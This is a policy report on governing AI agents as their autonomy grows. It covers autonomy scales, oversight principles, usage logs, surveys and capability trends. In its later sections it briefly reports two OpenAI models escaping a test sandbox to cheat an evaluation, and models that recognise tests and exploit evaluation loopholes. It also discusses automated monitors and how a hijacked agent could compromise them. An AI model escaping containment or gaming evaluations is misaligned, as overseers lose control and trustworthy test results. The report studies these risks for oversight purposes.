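# Governing AI agents as their autonomy grows

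## What autonomy means for an AI agent, and which principles govern it now

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Besides writing replies as a chatbot does, it can run code, send messages, change records or make payments. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and other software passes the model's instructions to the tools. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and, increasingly, handle business that involves money.

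Governing agents means deciding what they may do, checking what they have done and settling who is responsible for the result. Organisations rely on a few principles. A person approves the agent's important actions. The agent can access only the systems it needs, and someone can stop it. Its makers and owners test it before release and monitor it afterwards, and a person or company is responsible for what it does. These principles are easy to follow when an agent does short, supervised tasks. It is less clear that they work when agents act for longer, in greater numbers and with less supervision.

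Suppose a company uses an agent for its purchasing. At first the agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and drafts a payment. It drafts 40 a day, and a clerk checks and releases each one. Later, when the company has grown and trusts the agent more, the agent makes 4,000 payments a day itself.

### Autonomy, capability and access

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, compares the definitions of two leading AI developers. OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", emphasizes independence. Anthropic's depends on whether the language model directs its own steps and tool use. A program that calls one tool when told to and a program that pursues an objective for hours can both be called agents, though they need very different tests.

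Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models as agents, avoids much of this difficulty by defining agents by their tools. A tool call is a single action that the agent takes through a tool. The purchasing agent makes one tool call to open an invoice, another to look up the supplier's bank details and another to send the money. An organisation can log tool calls, count them and block them one at a time, but it cannot always tell from single calls what they accomplish together. Anthropic acknowledges this limit for its own data.

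Three properties of an agent matter for its governance, and people often confuse them. Autonomy is how far the agent operates without a person's involvement. Capability is what the agent is able to do, regardless of what it is permitted to do. Access is the data, tools and systems it can reach. The three often increase together, because people tend to give a more capable model more tools and less supervision, but they can also vary independently.

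The clearest illustration comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which runs all day in the background, working through large volumes of sums with no one watching. It has high autonomy and very little access. Now imagine one with a browser, a code editor and a file system that asks its user before every step. It has wide access and little autonomy. The same model could drive both, so neither arrangement reveals much about capability. (Feng and colleagues write of "agency" where access is meant here. Their term covers the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and in practice the tools set its limits.)

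Access also comes in degrees, which *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) grades in five steps. At the first step, the model only reasons over text it is given. The second adds safe local tools, and the third adds reading from outside sources. The fourth covers writes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, and the fifth covers writes that are hard to undo, such as payments. The step depends on the deployment, since the same model may have read-only rights to a database in one office and write rights in another. Approval doesn't change the step, because a payment that the bank will not reverse is still irreversible after a clerk has signed it.

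Although the two properties are separate by definition, Safin and Balta argue that designers cannot sensibly choose them separately. When people are less available to catch mistakes, the agent must stick more closely to what it does reliably, so its access should be narrower. A stronger model loosens this constraint because it makes fewer mistakes. Their design advice rests on reasoning and two worked cases from the public sector, and the curves they draw to show the trade-off are not based on measurements.

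### Five levels of autonomy

The scale that Feng and colleagues propose runs from L1 to L5 and takes its names from the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | What control remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for particular subtasks | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves its suggestion |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent | The user can edit the agent's work and take over at any point |
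| L3 | Consultant | Gives advice, preferences and corrections while the agent plans and does most of the work | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
| L4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck, lacks a password or needs consent to a consequential action | The user can refuse, and can settle beforehand which actions need consent |
| L5 | Observer | Follows the agent through its activity logs | An emergency off-switch |

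To show that the autonomy level can change while everything else stays the same, they give one agent the same request five times, with the same model, tools and computer, asking it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At L1, the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. At L2, the two divide the plan, and the user might give the agent the reading but keep the data analysis. At L3, the agent draws up the plan, submits it to the user for comment and later asks which literature deserves a closer look. At L5, the user receives a finished report.

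L3 and L4 are closer than they look in the table. Before writing a report, an L3 agent may ask what the user wants from it, while an L4 agent chooses a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to approve it. The user still has a say at L4, but the agent has framed the choice.

In the original scale, the observer at L5 can only read logs and shut the agent off. Feng and colleagues doubt that this is often worth the risk, since small errors can compound over many steps with nobody to correct them. They make exceptions for closed test environments and for tasks so complex that a person's input would make the result worse. In Safin and Balta's looser adaptation, the observer monitors the agent, reviews the cases it flags and can intervene. This is close to supervision by exception, in which an agent acts while a person watches and steps in when something looks wrong.

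On this scale the purchasing agent starts at L4. It does all the preparatory work itself, then waits for the clerk's consent before any money is spent. (If the clerk regularly rewrites the drafts, the arrangement is also partly L2.) By the later stage the company has made two changes that are easy to mistake for one. It has taken the clerk out of the process, which raised the agent's autonomy to L5. It has also given the agent the right to pay, which expanded its access from drafts that anyone can delete to payments that are hard to recover.

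Safin and Balta see both the greatest value and the highest barriers to deployment in agents that combine high autonomy with high access. Their example is an agent that runs a procurement process from end to end. The company could limit the agent's autonomy by sending doubtful invoices back to the clerk. In one of their worked cases, a public body does this with incoming documents. The agent sorts and forwards most of them unattended at L5, but those it classifies with low confidence drop to L4 and go to an expert.

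The example shows two limits of the scale. First, it records the user's role but not the volume of payments, so the two stages are only one level apart even though the number of payments has risen a hundredfold. Second, the "user" can be hard to identify inside a company. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which may be another AI agent, so an agent could be at L4 with no human involved in its approvals. Even where the user is human, *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that the person working with the AI is not always the one who chose its autonomy or who bears responsibility for the consequences. In the example, the clerk did not decide that the agent should pay suppliers by itself. Some frameworks, such as the one in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), therefore define levels by decision-making authority within the organisation.

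### Who sets the level

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a deliberate design decision. Given a model and a set of tools, the developer chooses how much to involve the user, and can require even a very capable agent to ask before each action. If they are right, an outside body could examine the design and certify the highest level at which the agent will operate, as they propose.

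Anthropic describes autonomy differently, as "an emergent characteristic of a deployment" that the model, the user and the product produce together. A developer's choice of default settings therefore determines only part of it. For example, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, requires the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval, and many do as they gain experience. The model also sometimes stops to ask a question when it could have carried on.

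Evidence from other products supports this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the L1 to L5 scale to 30 prominent agents and found that most cover a range of levels. The same chat product can run at L1 in ordinary conversation and at L3 to L5 in its research mode. Platforms where businesses build their own agents sit at L1 or L2 while someone designs the agent, and often at L3 to L5 once the agent is running and a new email or changed record can trigger it.

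The two accounts are largely compatible, since an agent's design determines which levels are possible and its use determines which of them occurs. An organisation can decide on the agent's granted autonomy, meaning how much autonomy it allows, which may be less than the agent is capable of. It then has to check whether practice matches that decision. If the purchasing company's policy puts the agent at L4 but the clerk releases every draft without opening it, the agent is working very close to L5 without anyone having decided that it should.

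Finding out is hard because there is no settled way to measure autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose having an agent attempt benchmark tasks alone, then with increasing help from a user, until it reaches a set success rate. The help it needed determines its level. But a better model needs less help, so a new model could raise an agent from L4 to L5 with no change to its design, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is independent of capability. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, instead read the code that runs the agent and score it for impact and oversight. This is cheaper and safer than running the agent, but it misses how people behave when they use it, which is the whole difficulty in the clerk's case.

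### Five principles

An early statement of how to govern agents came from OpenAI in December 2023, when its leading model, GPT-4, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, proposed seven practices:

1. evaluating whether the agent suits the task
2. constraining its actions and requiring approval for some of them
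3. setting its default behaviour
4. making its activity legible
5. monitoring it automatically
6. making its actions attributable to someone
7. keeping it interruptible

They divide these among three parties. The developer builds the model, the deployer builds and operates the system around it, and the user gives it goals. In the purchasing example, an AI company is the developer and the clerk is the user. The purchasing company is a deployer because it puts the agent to work and connects it to the bank. A software firm that supplied the agent would also be a deployer. The seven practices overlap a good deal, so this report groups them into five principles to test against growing autonomy.

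Approval, the most familiar of these, means that a person consents to a particular action before the agent takes it. Shavit and colleagues want it for decisions that are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error, such as a large, irreversible financial transaction. Part of their third practice also belongs here. Developers can train a model to ask when it is unsure what the user wants, which brings a person into situations that no rule covers. They warn that too many questions make the agent tiresome to use.

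Limiting the agent's access and being able to stop it cover the rest of the second practice and all of the seventh. The deployer should rule out some actions altogether, and an agent can also "time out" until someone reauthorises it. The company might stop the purchasing agent only partly, by withdrawing its payment credentials but letting it read invoices, or shut it down entirely, along with any further agents it has started. If the agent halts halfway through a batch of payments, someone needs to know which suppliers it has paid, so Shavit and colleagues suggest that an agent should prepare a fallback procedure in advance.

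Three of the practices cover testing and monitoring. Before release, the deployer or the user checks that the agent does the job reliably under conditions close to the real ones. This is difficult because agents carry out long sequences of actions, so even if failure is rare at each step, it is likely to happen at some point in the sequence. While the agent is in use, the deployer gives the user a record of its actions and, where possible, its reasoning. People may not have time to read the whole record, so a second AI system can read it for them. If the second system is the same model, it may double the running cost, or more than double it if it writes out its own reasoning. A malicious instruction that takes control of the agent may also take control of the system monitoring it.

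Accountability means that at least one person, company or other legal entity, and never the AI system alone, answers for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. Shavit and colleagues illustrate the need for it with an example in which a user tells an agent to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have chosen not to let the agent make purchases, and the airline could have insisted on a human customer. Each can blame the others, but agreed practices for each party would make it possible to tell who fell short. Attribution helps when the responsible party is hard to identify, because an agent that carries an identifier can be traced to its user.

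The 2023 list implies the last principle, matching autonomy to evidence, but doesn't give it a heading. Shavit and colleagues write that while tests of agents remain immature, deployers and users may have to rely more on other measures, such as human approval. They leave open how the need for approval should vary with a model's measured reliability. Applied as a rule, the principle would let the purchasing agent move from L4 to L5 only when its record at L4 justifies the move. Later proposals, such as autonomy certificates and permission levels inside companies, build on this idea.

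Shavit and colleagues call the practices insufficient even for the systems that existed when they wrote, and point out that none of the practices protects agents from being hijacked. They expect that society may have to agree on new practices for each more capable class of system.

### Preconditions

Each principle works only while certain preconditions hold, so a principle can fail even when everyone follows it. One precondition of approval is that the approver has time to read what he approves. Shavit and colleagues touch on this when they note that a user with many decisions to approve must make each one quickly and with less thought.

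At the purchasing company, a clerk who spends an eight-hour day reviewing 40 drafts has 12 minutes for each. That is enough to open the invoice, compare it with the order and ring the supplier if the bank details have changed. If the volume reached 4,000 and the company kept the clerk's approval as a safeguard, the clerk would have about seven seconds per payment. The records would still show a human approval beside every payment, but the clerk would not have time to make those checks. To restore the 12 minutes, the company would need 100 clerks.

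## How much independence deployed agents have

Nobody knows how many organisations are like the purchasing company, where an agent does work that a clerk controls only on paper. Evidence comes from AI companies' logs of how people use their agents, product documentation that describes what an agent can do without its user, and surveys of executives about their own firms. Only the logs record what people did, and the most detailed public analysis of such logs is Anthropic's February 2026 study.

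### Logs of real use

Anthropic drew on Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions, and on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which other companies build products on its models. The sample covers thousands of customers, but only as separate calls. Privacy constraints kept staff from reading the records, so Claude classified them, judging for instance how risky an action was and whether a person was involved.

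A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn takes about 45 seconds and has hardly changed, but the longest turns have grown. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suspects that this was partly because the number of users doubled within weeks, and partly because people came back from the holidays to more tightly defined work.

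Turn length is a crude measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, so its turns may get shorter even as people leave it alone more. Turn length rose smoothly, however, and if capability alone had driven the rise, it should have jumped with each new model. Anthropic infers that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed, and that existing models could work with more autonomy than people give them. Similarly, among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

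Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to letting the agent work and intervening when needed.

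That reading is plausible, but the numbers have other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder work, which needs more correction. Claude Code's default settings push beginners towards approval. Only heavy users ever reach 750 sessions, so part of the difference may come from the kind of people they are rather than the experience they have gained. The logs also don't show whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns that ran without interruption. Establishing whether either habit catches mistakes would take a controlled test.

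Claude Code supplies some of its own supervision by stopping to ask users questions. On the most complex tasks, it stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. When it stops, it offers a choice between approaches 35% of the time and seeks approval or confirmation 11% of the time. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. If a later model asked less often, people would be less involved even if no one had changed a setting.

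On the API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, show some form of human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's explanation for the difference is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Across the sample, 73% of tool calls appear to have a person in the loop, 80% come from agents with at least one safeguard, and only 0.8% look irreversible.

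Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as an upper bound. Its researchers checked Claude's classifications and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement when there was none. For example, a record might contain a customer's message only because the agent was moderating it. The figures can also miss human involvement, since a company may review an agent's output later in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

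The 0.8% figure is only partly reassuring, because it counts calls and not jobs. If the purchasing agent made 100 calls to check each invoice and one to pay it, about 1% of its calls would be irreversible, but every job would end with money leaving the company. The sampling also gives extra weight to work that takes many small steps, and nearly half of the calls come from software engineering, where people can test the result before releasing it. Some of the riskiest calls may not be real. Anthropic believes many of the apparent attempts to steal data were security tests, and it can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades that some agents ordered ever took place.

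A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, again using a model to read the transcripts. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, or about 16 when Claude also made most of the planning decisions.

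Users who know the subject well tend to delegate more. In sessions that Claude rated as expert, an instruction led to about 12 actions, compared with five in novice sessions, and the expert sessions succeeded more often. An accountant who can state exactly which rules a script must follow may be able to safely leave more of the writing to the agent. If so, long chains of actions do not by themselves show that a user is neglecting to supervise the agent.

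The figures on turns, approvals and decisions cover only interactive sessions, in which a person is at the keyboard. Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive use, which its second study excludes, is a substantial share of activity. The best data on how people supervise agents therefore omit much of the use that is likely to be least supervised. The data also all come from one provider, whose customers may not resemble those of its competitors.

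### What the products allow

The 2025 AI Agent Index covers more developers, but it describes products rather than how people use them. Staufer and colleagues rated its 30 agents from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, without testing them. The ratings are as of 31 December 2025, according to the index's *Further Details*.

| Type of product | Number of agents | Usual autonomy level | Safety fields with no public information |
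|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | L1 to L3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | L4 to L5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | L1 to L2 in design, L3 to L5 once deployed | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Chat products are lower on the scale because the user and the agent take turns. Browser agents work alone for longer. With Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, the user sends a request and then has little chance to steer until the agent finishes. Other products stop at particular steps, and Staufer and colleagues found four browser agents that ask for the user's consent before actions such as logging in or paying.

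The increase in autonomy from design to deployment matters most for a company like the one in the example. HubSpot, which sells software for sales and marketing, lets customers build agents by filling in templates. Its product requires approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts when a record changes can run in the background without approval, at L5. An employee who worked closely on building such an agent may have no part in its daily work. A manager who saw only the design stage would underestimate how independent the agent is.

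The AI Agent Index is weak evidence that agents are becoming more autonomous, although its website describes autonomy as rising alongside the number of releases. Its compilers substantially revised the selection criteria and information fields after the 2024 edition, so the two editions are not directly comparable. They also included only products that could operate at L2 or above. The levels show that highly autonomous agents are on general sale, but not how common they are among all agents or how often customers use them with that much autonomy.

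The disclosure findings are firmer because they concern what developers had made public. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, 240 fields in all, and found nothing for 135 of them. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Nine developers had published results on capability benchmarks, often without matching safety results. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in only one.

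A developer may have run tests even if its field is empty. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Still, a buyer can't rely on a test whose result it has never seen. Developers have published safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the underlying model, for only four of the 13 agents that the Index places at the frontier of autonomy. The table also shows that chat products, where users keep the most control, have the best documentation.

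### What companies report about themselves

Surveys cover far more organisations, but they rely on what respondents know and choose to tell. The consultancy McKinsey questioned 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for its annual survey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

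The numbers are much lower within any one function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press summary of the survey, gives 12% for IT, 11% for knowledge management, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing. McKinsey defines an agent by its capability, as a system that can plan and execute several steps of a workflow autonomously. A company whose agent drafts payments for a clerk and a company whose agent sends the money would both count as users, so the survey measures how widely companies use agents but not how much autonomy they give them.

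Companies are more cautious in other surveys, which cover what they would permit agents to do. PYMNTS, a research and news company that covers payments, reported in November 2026 that 89% of large US firms use agentic AI. Yet 78% would limit agents to reading company directories, and only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval (L4) or act independently (L5). Because the 20% figure combines both levels, the share willing to remove approval may be smaller.

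A survey of more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries by Tata Consultancy Services, an IT company, similarly found that only 10% of companies let AI agents make decisions in several business functions without human sign-off, according to the Russian trade outlet Sostav. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte asked 501 executives how widely they use agents. About 15% reported coordinated, large-scale use of several agents, and 42% were testing a small number, according to the Russian business magazine Инк (Inc.).

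In August 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked organisations that already deploy autonomous agents whether they let agents change live software based on automated tests, with no human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% either allowed this for certain changes or were preparing to within a year. This figure is much higher than Tata's, partly because the survey covered only existing users and counted plans.

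The figure for the same question was 75% in July. A month is a short time for so many firms to change policy, and the two survey waves may have reached different people, so the fall is weak evidence of a retreat. Still, it is a reason not to assume that firms only move towards more autonomy. None of the surveys would reveal the purchasing company's problem, because an executive there would truthfully report that a clerk approves every payment.

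### AI research at the AI companies

The fastest reported change is inside the companies that build the models. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without a person. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, but none was at AL5.

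The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported in September 2026 that, to produce these numbers, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating. The steep rise is credible evidence of an upward trend, but the exact percentage deserves less confidence because outsiders cannot repeat the exercise and the model is rating its own contribution.

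Mint also reports that in August about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of those. Researchers also supervise their own agents, but at this volume company-wide monitoring depends almost entirely on software.

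Human attention is already scarce in ordinary engineering at Anthropic, as it is for the clerk with seven seconds per payment, even though the company knows its agents better than almost any customer could. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become the bottleneck.

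OpenAI reports a similar trend using a different measure. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the company's estimates of the share of research tasks that agents completed without human intervention. Between March and October 2026, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. Results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. OpenAI adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct.

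METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, provided a partial outside check on Anthropic in a November 2026 review, after spending 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR concluded that human researchers remain in control and that most of the speedup in Anthropic's AI development comes from using the models as assistants. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part.

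This is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work. Claude still has a supervisor when it leads a task at AL4, and the tasks it leads may not be the most important ones. In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that, in METR's view, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

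He also concedes that "we redacted a lot". The Argentine outlet Diario Popular reports in *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions. METR therefore warned that the public would have to trust its judgement more than usual. The review is better evidence than a company's own account of itself, but readers cannot check it.

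### Time horizons and the pace of change

METR is better known for measuring what models can do. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at 80% success.

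A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person five hours, not to five hours of unsupervised work by the model, which may finish in a fraction of that time. The tests take place in what Anthropic calls an idealised setting, where no one interrupts and mistakes have no real consequences. They use a success rate of 50%, far below what most organisations would accept before letting an agent act alone. Checking a draft payment takes the purchasing company's clerk 12 minutes, which is well within a current model's horizon. But that doesn't establish how often the agent would pay a forged invoice, or whether anyone has given it permission to pay.

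Anthropic compares METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 with the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code, which lasts about 42 minutes. It warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, but concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The smooth growth in turn length supports that conclusion better than the comparison does. The size of the gap is unknown because no one has measured capability and granted autonomy on the same tasks. Anthropic also sells these agents, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that customers could safely delegate more.

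The two measures have also moved differently. The longest turns grew at about the same rate as METR's horizons in the last months of 2025, but from mid-January the turns became shorter while the horizons kept rising. By May 2026, METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, a range in which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

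Capability has grown much faster than the use of agents in most firms. Capability that doubles every 89 days grows roughly 17-fold in a year, and capability that doubles every four months grows eightfold. Over a comparable period, the share of large organisations scaling agents in McKinsey's survey grew by about half, while the share of smaller ones did not grow at all. The ratio between these growth rates is meaningless because they measure different things, but the contrast makes it unlikely that better models lead directly to wider deployment.

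No published data series tracks how much autonomy organisations grant their agents over time. The logs show more delegation in programming, at least among experienced users and in the longest turns. The research figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, which the companies reported themselves, show a steep rise within months. Surveys of other businesses show more agents but no clear trend in what firms let them do alone. That could change quickly wherever a model can already do more than its owner allows, because the owner can grant it more autonomy by changing a setting.

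## The argument for governing autonomy before it arrives

An organisation can raise an agent's autonomy in a minute, but it needs much longer to train reviewers, build a monitoring system or persuade a government to change the law. The argument for governing autonomy in advance starts from this mismatch. It has five premises:

1. Organisations will grant agents more autonomy.
2. Every principle for governing agents works only while certain preconditions hold.
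3. Some of those preconditions weaken as autonomy grows.
4. Replacements for the weakened safeguards take longer to build than autonomy takes to grow.
5. Acting early costs less than acting late.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. For example, if organisations kept their agents at today's levels of autonomy, there would be nothing to prepare for, and if acting late were no worse than acting early, everyone could wait.

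The premises come from different sources. Chan, Salganik and colleagues argued in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) that such systems would spread and that people should anticipate the harms instead of reacting to them. The premise about preconditions generalises Shavit and colleagues' remark that people who must approve many actions give each one less thought. Policy groups and scientific panels have since argued that safeguards weaken as agents improve and that institutions adapt too slowly. The claim that acting early is easier has the longest history and the most serious opponents.

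### Will organisations grant more autonomy?

Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic when its operator doesn't specify the method, when it affects the world without a person in between, when it pursues a measurable objective, and when its decisions build on one another over a long period. Autonomy corresponds mostly to the second of these. A factory robot can work without a person in between, but they don't consider it agentic because it affects only the product it is making.

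In 2023 Chan and colleagues expected more agentic systems mainly because people have reasons to want them. A system that needs less human labour is cheaper to run, and one that chooses its own method may find a better solution than its operators would have specified. Armed forces worry about rivals that make decisions without waiting for a person, while researchers and companies gain prestige from building such systems. Agency can also increase unintentionally, since training that improves a model in general may improve its planning too. They also noted that hardly any regulation stood in the way at the time, which is less true now that the EU and some US states have AI laws.

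They also considered whether the frequent failures of AI products might put buyers off, but thought hype and heavy investment would outweigh this. The evidence so far is mixed. Delegation has grown quickly in programming and AI research, but surveys of other firms show more agents without a clear rise in what firms let them do alone.

A more fundamental objection is that autonomy doesn't have to increase. As Feng and colleagues argue, a developer can make even a very capable agent ask before each action. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, go further and argue that development should stop short of full autonomy. Their scale measures how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model processes text but doesn't affect what the program does next. At successive levels, it chooses between paths, picks tools and their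 inputs, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They argue that this freedom could let it override human control, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control. They based this view on claims about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles, sorting the benefits and risks by the value at stake, such as accuracy. A model's error might lead a simple agent to pick the wrong tool, whereas in a multi-step agent one error can cause others. Some benefits also grow with autonomy, including how much help the agent gives. They catalogue the risks carefully but don't measure how fast those risks rise as autonomy grows.

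The proposal weakens the argument less than it first appears to, because Mitchell and colleagues are recommending what developers should do, and the premise is a prediction about how organisations will act. If they are right that nobody should build such agents, someone has to write and enforce that limit before the agents are common, which is a way of governing in advance.

The limit would also be hard to apply. Coding agents already write and run code, so whether they are fully autonomous in this sense depends on how well their constraints hold. In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of the isolated environment where the company was testing them and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for publishing AI models. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that nobody had ordered them to do it and that they were trying to cheat on an evaluation.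 (Mitchell and her co-authors wrote their paper at Hugging Face.)

Some critics object to predicting more autonomy, because calling it inevitable excuses the people who choose it. The AI100 report, which a Stanford-convened panel publishes every five years, recommends that societies treat the course of AI as a collective decision and not as destiny, according to Infobae. Chan and colleagues accept the danger but answer that the same person can campaign to ban a use of AI and study how to limit the harm if the campaign fails. Even if more autonomy is not inevitable in any organisation, preparation makes sense if it is likely in many of them.

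### What the principles depend on

Each principle has preconditions. Approval requires time to read, stopping an agent requires someone to notice that it should stop, and accountability requires a party that others can identify. It is harder to tell whether losing any one of these preconditions matters, because organisations rarely rely on a single safeguard.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best case that it doesn't. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies, but over decades and under human control. They argue that having a person approve every action is an extreme form of oversight that removes most of the benefit of automation, so the person either approves actions without checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. They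 list several options between that extreme and trusting the model completely: audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a threshold, minimal access rights and designs that make actions reversible. If the purchasing company's clerk stopped reading drafts, a daily spending cap could still limit the loss.

Layers like these help only if they fail for different reasons. If one malicious instruction takes over both the agent and its monitor, the danger Shavit and colleagues warned of, both safeguards fail together. A spending cap is more independent, since it works even if the agent, the monitor and the clerk all miss a forged invoice. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore weaken the premise without refuting it. An organisation still needs to do some work in advance to find out which of its safeguards depend on the same condition.

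### Which preconditions weaken

People have less time to review each action as the number of actions grows. Tests can also become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. This problem comes from more capable models rather than less supervision, but it matters most when nobody is supervising the agent, because the organisation then relies most heavily on the test results.

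People may also behave differently when they delegate. Infobae describes an experiment, published in *Nature* in 2025, in which people could give an AI system only a general goal for a task, such as making more money. The share who acted honestly fell from 95% to as low as 12%. A purchasing manager who would never personally delay a small supplier's payment might tell an agent to "improve cash flow" and not ask how. One experiment can't show how managers behave at work, but it is a reason not to assume that people will instruct an agent as carefully as they would do the work themselves.

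*Agentic AI Demands a New Governance Playbook* (2026), an article from BBB National Programs, a US nonprofit that runs self-regulation schemes for industry, argues that these changes call for new principles because existing ones assume that people can control a system, that it behaves consistently and that it needs validation only at deployment. Yet the article also calls the existing principles "a good foundation", and Shavit and colleagues had proposed versions of three of its four additions in 2023: tiers of autonomy with limits on tools and permissions, continuous evaluation, and an identity with an audit trail for every agent. Only the fourth, training ethical reasoning into the agent itself, moves much of the responsibility from the organisation to the model.

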